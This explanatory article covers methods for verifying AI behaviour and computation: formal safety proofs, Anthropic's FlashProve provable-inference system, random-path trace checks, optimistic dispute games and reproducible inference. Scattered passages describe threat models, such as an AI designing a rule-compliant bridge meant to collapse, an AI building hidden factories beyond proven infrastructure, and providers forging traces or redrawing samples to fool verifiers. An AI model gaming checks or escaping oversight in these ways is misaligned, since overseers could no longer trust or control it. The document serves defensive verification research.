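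Even so, the formal statement can fail to match the intended claim. Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, describes a test of the AI prover Aristotle on 823 textbook problems. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the question. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, created such a mismatch on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this rule to write a version of the conjecture in which 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 is 0. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

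The synthesiser's rule could be misstated just as easily. Suppose it required that "a valid signature for $s$ exists" instead of "the program has received a valid signature for $s$". In standard signature schemes, a valid signature exists for every message, even if nobody has computed it. The machine could then make smallpox without receiving a signature and still satisfy the rule.

An expert could spot that mistake because the rule's intended meaning is clear, but "harm" has no agreed meaning to compare a formal version against. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework in which a verifier checks an AI's plans against a model of the world and a safety specification. A sceptic who had declined to co-author that paper suggested trying to write the model and specification for a biology lab, so that they block unsafe outcomes without also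 blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis. This is difficult because the same experiment can help to defend against a virus or to make it worse, depending on who uses the results.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and that the world is not made of symbols. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that the software was free of certain internal faults, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

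Scale is another obstacle. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need 1.4 billion terabytes.

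Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove things. For a weight bouncing on an ideal spring, one can prove without simulation that total energy stays constant, which limits the weight's motion for all time. Another participant doubted that such shortcuts exist for minds built from neural networks. The spring example is a fair answer to the claim that proof always needs simulation, but nobody in the discussion offered a comparable law for viruses or minds.

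Defenders of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that it allows limits on the probability of harm and does not demand certainty. Dickson answered that a synthesiser with a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon would be of little interest. A much lower limit would be useful but would need a much better model.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the synthesiser they receive matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. FlashProve's machine-checked protocol addresses the same doubt about online models, but a buyer of the synthesiser would still need to inspect the hardware or trust its maker.

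In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems but expected modelling the world to be the bottleneck. The 2026 results therefore strongly support the part of the plan that Dickson disputed least.

### Securing infrastructure first

Omohundro replied mainly that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious plan than Omohundro's own. He was "focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks", which means software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. A proof that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials requires no theory of harm. Human experts had already verified a small operating system core, seL4, and Tegmark's team is working on the messaging app Signal. This version of the proposal is the most convincing because the specifications are feasible to write and AI can do the laborious part.

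One participant in the discussion distinguished between proving that a program can withstand attacks and proving that it will not harm anything else. The second proof would have to cover every unknown bug that the program might trigger in any database on the internet. Omohundro's approach is to verify the databases too, but each remains a possible target until someone has verified it.

Omohundro also hoped to turn engineering rules into formal specifications, so that an AI could prove that its bridge design followed them. Another participant objected that these rules assume an honest engineer. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that met every rule but would still fall, and its proof of compliance would be valid. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand such an adversary and said stronger rules were needed.

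Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* proposes several projects, including a simpler test case, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. A sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 the project would have failed or not been tried. One of the proponents wanted to accept, subject to working out the terms.

Even perfect infrastructure would restrain only an AI that depended on it, as with Carlson's ledger. One critic imagined an AI using self-copying machines to build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that is in place the most dangerous. He suggested that countries could agree to sensor networks that provably report only signs of a hidden AI, but said he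 did not yet understand well how this would play out. An AI with more modest aims could look for somebody with an old DNA synthesiser instead of building a secret factory.

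## Proving which model answered: Anthropic's FlashProve

Some customers of online AI models do not get what they ordered, like Dickson's buyer of a DNA synthesiser. In summer 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Their paper, *Model Equality Testing*, compared each service's answers with answers from the weights Meta had released. The answers from 11 services differed by more than chance would explain.

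This does not show that 11 companies cheated, because a service may have rounded the weights to save memory or had a software bug. The comparison also needs the original weights, so outsiders cannot repeat it for closed models such as Claude, and they don't know how often a substitute answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists further ways to save money, such as skipping some of a model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting the time a model spends reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. According to Song, the text alone does not reveal any of these if the provider uses them rarely enough.

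FlashProve is Anthropic's attempt to let customers check which model answered them, using provable inference. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released the prototype on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

### Commit, answer, prove, verify

The provider first commits to the weights by encoding them and deriving a short fingerprint from them, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's technical report. This took about 39 minutes for Maverick. Each customer then makes a single 6.24 MB download containing the commitment and two accompanying proofs.

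The provider answers each prompt at normal speed. Separate hardware later reruns the model on the finished text and records the matrix multiplications, rounding and other steps. It then produces a proof that these steps used the committed weights and led to the answer. The customer's verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, and accepts or rejects it. The verifier doesn't need a GPU or the weights.

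Generating the proof after sending the answer spares the customer a wait, but the customer may act on a tampered answer before learning that it has no valid proof. If an attacker has used the answer to leak a secret, a failed check cannot undo the leak.

The proof also does not show which model originally wrote the text. If a small model answered "Paris" and the large model the provider committed to would have said the same, the provider can still produce a valid proof. This does not harm the customer, and the provider saves nothing on that request because it has to run the large model to make the proof.

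### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Large language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking a product can take far less work than computing it. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

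The verifier picks a random vector, say $r = (3, 7)$, and multiplies it by $B$ to get $(57, 77)$. Multiplying that by $A$ gives $(211, 479)$. The verifier then computes $Cr$ and also gets $(211, 479)$, so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the second entry of $Cr$ would have been 486 instead of 479, and the claim would have failed.

Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns each in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of single numbers. The check takes 75 million, because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.

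A cheating prover who knew $r$ in advance could pass the test with a wrong matrix. For example, 43 and 50 could be replaced with 50 and 47, because $50 \times 3 + 47 \times 7$ is still 479. The prover therefore has to commit to $C$ before the Fiat–Shamir heuristic supplies $r$. If $C$ is wrong, some row of $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry. Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one value of the matching entry of $r$ can hide that error. When each entry of $r$ is chosen at random from about $2^{64}$ numbers, a wrong matrix has at most about a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of passing. A second test with a fresh vector would lower this to about 1 in $2^{128}$, the security level FlashProve aims for.

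### Reading a few numbers out of billions

In the matrix example the verifier sees all three matrices, but FlashProve's customer must not see the weights, and could not read billions of them in a few seconds anyway. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, that FlashProve relies on interactive oracle proofs. In these proofs, the prover commits to very long lists of numbers and the verifier reads only a few entries, chosen at random.

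Random reading would normally miss a single false number in a long list, so the prover first encodes the data with a Reed–Solomon code, which ensures that changing one number changes most of the encoded list. For example, the data 3 and 5 become the line $3 + 5x$, whose values at $x = 0, 1, \dots, 7$ are 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 9, 15, 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45, so the two lists agree only in the first place. A verifier who reads one random place has a 7 in 8 chance of noticing the difference. Ten independent readings all miss it about once in a billion times.

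The prover puts the encoded list in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, then reveals only the entries the verifier requests. But a dishonest prover could fill the list with numbers that don't lie on a line. A proximity test rules out any list that is far from a proper encoding. One common test folds the list by combining the values at $x$ and $-x$. For example, the values of $3 + 5x$ at 1 and −1 are 8 and −2. Half their sum is 3, and half their difference, divided by $x = 1$, is 5. The values at 2 and −2 are 13 and −7, which again give 3 and 5. The verifier sends a random number, say 10, and the prover combines each pair into $3 + 10 \times 5 = 53$. Every pair on the line gives 53. If the prover had changed the 13 to 15, that pair would have given 59. With longer polynomials, the prover repeats the folding until all the entries should be the same number.

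Revealing entries in the list can leak the data, so the prover mixes in random numbers. For example, to hide the number 3, it could choose a random slope $s$ and encode the line $3 + sx$. The verifier learns nothing about the secret from the value at $x = 1$, because any secret could produce that value with some slope. With the value at a second point, the verifier could work out the line and therefore the secret.

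Each FlashProve commitment can cover only a limited number of proofs, because every batch opens a few more places in the encoded weights, and eventually the random numbers no longer hide the weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, in line with Anthropic's figure of roughly 16 million. A service that proved 100 million requests a day would need a new commitment about every four hours.

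Proof systems work modulo a prime, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. Modulo 7, for instance, $3 \times 4$ is 5, so a prover could pass off 5 as the product. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which is much larger than the numbers that occur in a model. Sable uses a 31-bit prime because computers handle numbers of that size faster, but this meant Solberg had to prove for every step that the true value stays below the prime.

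### Steps that are not multiplication

Besides multiplying matrices, a language model uses functions such as softmax, GELU and LayerNorm. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that these functions cannot be written directly as additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, uses powers of $e$ to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to 1.

FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version that looks up values such as powers of $e$ in tables. Suppose three words have scores of 0, −1 and −2. A table in thousandths lists $e^0$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$ as 1,000, 368 and 135. These add up to 1,503, so the first word's share is 1,000 divided by 1,503, or about 0.665. The prover can show that this division is correct by multiplying, because $1{,}503 \times 665 + 505 = 1{,}000{,}000$ and the remainder, 505, is smaller than 1,503.

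What is left is to show that every value really came from the table, without the verifier looking up billions of values. Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose a prover looked up 5, 5 and 9 in a table that contains 5, 7 and 9. It commits to its lookups and to how often it used each entry, here 2, 0 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and compares two sums:

$$\frac{1}{10-5}+\frac{1}{10-5}+\frac{1}{10-9} \;=\; \frac{2}{10-5}+\frac{0}{10-7}+\frac{1}{10-9} \;=\; 1.4.$$

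Looking up 6, which is not in the table, would add a fraction to the left side, and the two sides would then be equal only by a lucky choice of random number.

LogUp adds fractions modulo a prime $p$. Adding the same fraction $p$ times gives 0, so a dishonest prover could use a false entry $p$ times without changing the sum. Sable's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) needs about 700 billion lookups, but its prime is only about 2 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of fewer than $p$.

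### Proving only the experts that ran

Maverick is a mixture of experts. In each of its expert layers, a small component called the router sends each token to one of 128 specialised blocks, and another block processes every token. As a result, each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights.

FlashProve records only the blocks that ran, so the amount of proving work depends on the 17 billion active weights. Proving a calculation that used all 400 billion would take over 20 times as much work. The commitment still has to cover all 128 experts, because the provider doesn't know in advance which ones a prompt will need.

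Because the proof leaves out the idle experts, it also checks the router's choice of the active one. Otherwise, the provider could send a token to an expert that the real model would not have used and get a different answer from genuine weights. The proof does not reveal which expert the router picked. FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which some companies also keep secret.

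### The test on Maverick

The team used one H100 (a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory) and 24 CPU cores. Maverick's weights take up about 232 GB, so the team kept them in the computer's main memory and loaded them onto the GPU a section at a time. They converted a public version of the model, with weights rounded to 4 bits, to integer arithmetic. Each request was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

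One request took about 58 seconds to prove. A batch of 24 took only about 223 seconds, because the GPU could work on several requests at once and the batch shared its checks of the weight commitment. Batching therefore raised throughput from 17.6 to 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) also reports 123 tokens per second for batches of 64, which Anthropic flags in its documentation as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

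Each proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it concerns. Checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on a single thread (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). An ordinary laptop could therefore do it, but downloading 19 MB and waiting about 20 seconds after every chat message would be impractical.

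The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in a request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked just one output token, so the system proved 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. When it checked every token of a reply, it got through 39.1 reply tokens per second.

### Earlier systems

Before FlashProve, zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for models of this size. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) estimated that the best available method required thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference, based on zkLLM, a 2024 system for models with up to 13 billion weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues worked on the much smaller GPT-2 in *zkGPT*. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translated a DeepSeek model into a form that SNARKs can verify,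 called ZK-DeepSeek. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues also addressed full inference in *DeepProve* (2026), and their software handles GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2.

| System | Model | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (smallest version about 0.1 billion) | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Conversion of the model to a SNARK-verifiable form |
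| DeepProve | GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 | Proofs of every layer, from the input to the next token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or 223 seconds for 24 such requests |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

VerInf is the closest comparison because it proved the same model. Its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check, longer than it took to produce. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine far weaker than an H100, which explains some of the difference in speed but not the difference in proof size.

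According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100. As of 12 August 2026, Attestable had not said which proof system it used or published anything that would let others repeat the test.

### The price and the baseline

Anthropic estimates that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. For the comparison, the team ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time per request as vLLM, or about 94 times as much when vLLM was under the heaviest load tested, because vLLM is more efficient when it is busy.

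The vLLM time covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text. Prefill is fast because the GPU can process many tokens together, whereas a model has to generate its answer one token at a time. The comparison is fair for the proving step, since the prover also starts from finished text. But a provider also has to generate the answer, so for long answers the proof would take less than 70 times the total time for prefill and generation.

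Solberg reports a lower overhead for Sable, 41 to 50 times, but measured it against Sable's own software for running the same integer model, so the two ranges cannot be compared. Solberg also calculated the proving time per active weight and token, which is a better measure. By this measure, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable is on ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on a mixture of experts. FlashProve's times also include hiding the weights, which Sable does not do, though FlashProve was tested on shorter texts.

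Social-media users quoted by 孙 wondered who would pay for such proofs. Proving a request in a full batch takes about nine seconds of GPU time, which costs less than one cent at $3 per GPU-hour. That is expensive for casual chat but very cheap for a security review or a disputed medical report. A provider could also prove a random 1% of its requests, which would add 70% to 95% to its GPU time for prefill.

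### What one proof covers

By default, a proof shows only that the committed model gave its highest score to the first token of the reply. If the answer begins "No, because the contract has expired", the proof covers "No" but not the reason. Customers can ask for a check of every token in the reply, which took no measurably longer in the test because the model computes a prediction at every position anyway, so the prover has already done most of the computation.

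The full check uses a looser standard than requiring each token to have the highest score, because that requirement would reject many honest answers. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches were independent and occurred at the lower rate, fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest 100-token answers would match at every position. The looser standard also gives a dishonest provider some room to choose between plausible words.

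Most chat services pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, which makes the text more varied than always taking the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). FlashProve does not check these random choices, so a provider could keep redrawing until the answer recommended its own product, and each word would still be one that the model might have written.

Sable shows how to close this gap. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 30% and "perhaps" 10%. Then "yes" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "no" those from 0.6 to 0.9, and "perhaps" those from 0.9 to 1, so a random number of 0.72 selects "no". Sable derives this number from a value that the customer sends, so the provider cannot draw again, and the proof covers the result. The proof also covers the rule for when an answer ends, whereas with FlashProve a provider can cut off an answer and prove the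 rest as if it were complete.

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a long document or a coding session. The limit matters because attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones, takes work that grows with the square of the length. In Sable's proofs of 16,384 tokens, attention takes up about half the work.

Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress", as Constantin reports, and it has not announced plans to attach these proofs to Claude's answers.

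### Integers and floating-point numbers

Song's main objection is that FlashProve proves a model no customer is using. Providers run their models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Because the order of operations can change the answer, repeated runs on AI chips can give different results. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve proves an integer version of the model instead.

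For long answers, the stand-in and the served model can diverge so much that an honest provider cannot produce a proof. Song points out that these failures also leak information. Whether a proof is possible depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay secret. A customer who sees which prompts fail could gradually learn something about those numbers.

Solberg proposes that a provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. This makes the model slightly worse. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at most 1.7 lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many customers would accept that, since providers already round weights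 to save money. But a provider would have to rebuild its serving software around the proof system.

Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the served model unchanged and spot-checks its calculations, allowing a margin for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could fake just under half of the computation without being caught. Song argues that the checks are still enough to catch ordinary cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, because that would make nearly every calculation wrong. FlashProve and Sable don't allow this share of false steps, so they give much stronger evidence, but they require a less convenient model.

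### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve, and the protocol's design choices can be hard for people to audit. The team therefore used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. These proofs cover a mathematical description of the protocol, not the software that customers depend on.

Anthropic published three programs: a prover, a fast verifier in C++ and a slow verifier in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier has no such proof, but it gave the same result as the slow one on every test. Such tests would probably miss a bug that only a carefully crafted false proof could trigger, so anyone with a lot at stake should run the slow verifier as well.

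The prover has not been formally verified, which puts the provider's secrets at risk. If a bug made the prover reuse random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs could leak the weights and still pass every check. This doesn't endanger the customer, because soundness holds even if the prover tries to cheat.

Anthropic also does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. For example, the code might round halves up where the Lean version rounds them down, and the theorem would then apply to a slightly different model. Somebody has to compare the three by hand, and Anthropic supplies an interactive tool for reading the Lean statements. Xena recommends a series of tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and reports that in many cases nobody has run them systematically.

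### Possible uses

Independent evaluators could benefit soonest, because they test a model before release but cannot tell whether customers later get the same one. If the evaluator and the customers all see the same commitment and check their answers against it, the provider can't quietly switch models between the test and the launch. Customers still have to rely on the evaluator's judgment of whether the model is any good.

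For open models, customers might want to compare the commitment with the published weights. Sable allows this because its commitment is a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute. FlashProve's commitment contains secret random numbers, so a customer who has downloaded Maverick cannot recompute it from the weights alone.

Anthropic also suggests proving that a search found nothing. Before releasing a software update, a company could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens searching it for security holes without finding any. At 110 tokens per second, proving a million tokens would take about two and a half hours on one H100. With the current limit, however, the search would be split into nearly 1,000 separate attempts, each too short for the model to read a large program. The verifier would also have to read the prompts to check that the model had been looking for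 security holes.

The most ambitious use is checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator could require a company to show that its chips were busy answering customers rather than training a more powerful model. FlashProve could show that the company had done a certain amount of inference, but the company could still be training on chips the regulator did not know about.

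## Cheaper checks: sampling, reruns and deposits

FlashProve checks every step of a model's calculation, so its proofs take a lot of computation. Much weaker checks may be enough against a provider that saves money by secretly serving a cheaper model. Such a provider has to cheat on thousands of answers, and each one is a chance to catch it. The customer can test a small random part of the work, or rely on someone else to repeat it. Many schemes also require a stake, a deposit that the provider loses if it is caught cheating.

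### One random path through the network

A neural network computes in layers. To get each number in a layer, called an activation, it multiplies activations from the layer before by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. The complete list of activations from one run is the trace. Anchuri and colleagues designed a protocol that checks only a small part of it:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
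2. The provider runs the model on a customer's prompt, puts the trace in a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the answer.
3. The customer picks a random activation in the output layer, then a random one of the activations that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the weights and activations that the customer needs to recompute this path, with Merkle proofs that they match the two commitments.
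5. The customer recomputes each activation on the path and rejects the answer if any is wrong.

Suppose an activation depends on two earlier ones with values 4 and 3, weighted by 0.5 and 2. The customer computes 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 8. A substitute model with a weight of 1.9 instead of 2 would produce 7.7, so its trace would fail this check.

Checking one random activation would take even less computation, but the team found that different models compute much the same things in their early layers, so a single check would often fail to tell two models apart. A path goes through every layer and ends at the prompt, which the customer already knows.

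The protocol depends on a statistical property called trace separation, where two models that give very different answers to a prompt also have very different traces. Some difference is unavoidable because the answer is the last part of the trace, but the difference must be widespread enough for a random path to include some of it. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks, so the team tested it.

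### Swapped models and forged traces

The first test used ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The team trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then showed both copies 3,522 pictures of dogs. They followed 50 random paths per picture. On each of the 176,100 paths, the average gap between the two models' activations was at least 0.070.

They also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Over 25 texts, the average gap between the two models grew from about 0.013 in the first of their 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

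A smarter cheat would forge a trace to fit the false answer. One attack on Llama-2-7B used an optimisation method to search for suitable activations. In about 3.5 million path tests, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the genuine ones. Another attack swapped the model's most and least likely next words, then adjusted the activations to match, and got as close as 0.031.

A customer would notice a gap of 0.031 only if rounding errors in honest runs are smaller than that. In a tiny test network, one attack got through every layer 73% of the time when the tolerance for such errors was 0.1, but never when it was 0.0001.

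These gaps measure how far the forged activations are from the genuine ones, but the customer checks whether each activation follows from the ones before it. An attacker could tamper with an early layer and run the genuine model from there. Every later step would pass, even if its activations were far from the genuine ones, and only the check at the altered layer could expose the fraud. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the checks would catch a swapped model than that they would catch a forged trace.

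### What the speed costs

The team compared their protocol with zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, on Llama-2-7B.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, plus about 0.007 per Merkle opening |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

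The saving would be smaller compared with FlashProve, which is much faster than zkLLM, but committing to a trace takes only a few milliseconds, which is fast enough to do for every answer.

In return, the customer gives up most of the soundness. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace. An attacker who can cheat in any way might need to change only one activation in a layer. In a layer of 4,096 activations, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, a random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding that change. A 90% chance of finding it would take more than 9,400 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they would total about 32 GB, more than the model itself. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

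The customer also has to choose the path after receiving the root, so the two sides must exchange messages. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which would pick the path by hashing instead, is risky here. If a false trace passed the check on one path in ten, a dishonest provider could keep making trivial changes and rehashing until the hash selected a path that passed, which would take about ten attempts.

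Because each check reveals some of the weights, the protocol suits open models best. For models with secret weights, the team suggests a zero-knowledge proof of the calculations on the path, which should still require much less computation than proving the whole run.

### Answers that stand unless someone objects

Blockchain developers often avoid proofs by accepting a result unless somebody disputes it. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applied this "optimistic" method to AI. A provider runs the model and posts the answer on a blockchain along with a stake. Other participants, called validators, can rerun the model during a challenge period, and the answer becomes final if nobody objects before the period ends.

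A smart contract settles any dispute, but it cannot rerun the model. Even multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers would use more than 3 billion gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, which is more than a whole block allowed. The two sides therefore narrow the dispute to a single step.

Suppose the run has a trillion steps. Both sides start from the same memory state but end with different ones. They compare Merkle roots of the memory at the halfway point. If the roots match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after 40 rounds they are left with one step whose starting state they agree on. The contract executes that step, and whoever was wrong loses their stake.

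In practice the dispute has two phases, because the simple virtual computer that the contract can imitate has at most 4 GB of memory, too little for a 26 GB version of LLaMA-7B. The two sides first use ordinary hardware at full speed to find the disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and then run only that operation on the virtual computer. Conway and colleagues could run the 7-billion-weight model on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU.

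One honest validator is enough to stop a false answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of 10 validators has a 50% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. This assumes that the validators are independent and that the honest ones actually check the answer.

They may not. If a provider almost never cheats, checking is a waste of money, but if nobody checks, the provider can cheat freely. Let $C$ be the cost of a check, $R$ the reward for catching a false answer and $L$ the validator's loss when one slips through. In equilibrium, the provider cheats with probability

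$$\frac{C}{R + L}.$$

If a check costs $0.001, the reward is $1 and there is no other loss, this rate is one answer in 1,000. Raising the provider's stake doesn't change the rate unless the validators' reward grows with it, because validators respond to a larger stake by checking less often.

Conway and colleagues propose surprise tests to keep validators checking answers. The provider first posts only a hash of its answer. Each validator then calculates the answer themselves, hashes it together with their blockchain address, and has to respond if the hash falls below a threshold. Validators who skip the calculation don't know whether they have to respond, and they pay a penalty if they miss a required response. If a check costs $0.001 and a validator has to respond to one answer in 1,000, any penalty above $1 makes checking worthwhile.

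The other drawback is the challenge period, which lasts seven days on the blockchain network Optimism, according to *AZR* (Virani, 2026). Virani warns that the method is fragile if a payment goes through before the period ends or if somebody can make challenges unprofitable. Validators also need the weights and the prompt to rerun the model, which rules out secret models and private conversations.

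### Why honest reruns disagree

A dispute game needs two honest runs to match exactly, or it will punish honest providers. opML ensures this with integer arithmetic, as FlashProve does, and with software that rounds the same way on every machine. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose sums depend on the order of addition.

The order changes mainly because providers batch many customers' requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the GPU splits long sums into different blocks depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the service is busy.

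*TAO* (2025) deals with this by allowing a margin of error for each operation. If the mathematical limit on rounding error is too loose to settle a dispute, a committee votes, so customers again have to trust a majority.

The alternative is to make the runs identical. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In September 2025 it reported 1,000 identical runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but the system processed about 61.5% less text per second. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

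Others have since looked for ways to do this with less slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for a reproducible answer could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. Its system generates text at full speed, then rechecks only the requests that need reproducibility and redoes any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to standard sizes, so that the usual fast programs split their sums the same way each time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes special GPU programs for a large commercial model and calls their slowdown negligible when the model generates text.

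Settings labelled "deterministic" can still give different results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and vLLM. On the model Gemma3-4B, results sometimes differed in all four configurations, for example when the software split up a prompt differently or reused earlier calculations. The team's own system, also called Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and machine-checked proofs cover its scheduling and main GPU calculations. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes, but more slowly than either program's normal mode. It works on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

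Qin and colleagues point out that a system that always answers with zeros would be perfectly reproducible. Reproducibility makes a rerun a fair test, but someone still has to do it with the right model.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the serving software unchanged and records the conditions of each run. An auditor can usually reproduce every bit if they know the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider divided the model among GPUs and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few programs that add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

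The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The software does not yet handle mixtures of experts, which most leading models use.

Rounding errors can then serve as evidence. If a provider secretly added its own work to a batch, the batch size would change, and often the rounding would too. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the results when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

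### Hiding test words in an encrypted prompt

An auditor who reruns a request has to see the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* instead covers the case where the user encrypts the prompt and the provider runs the model without being able to read it, so the user can hide a test in the encrypted prompt.

The user inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt and sets the model's attention so that they and the real prompt don't affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the correct model's output for the test tokens, and the user compares it with the output received, allowing for rounding. In the team's experiments, honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on their scale, while even one step of further training on a single text changed the output by at least 471.

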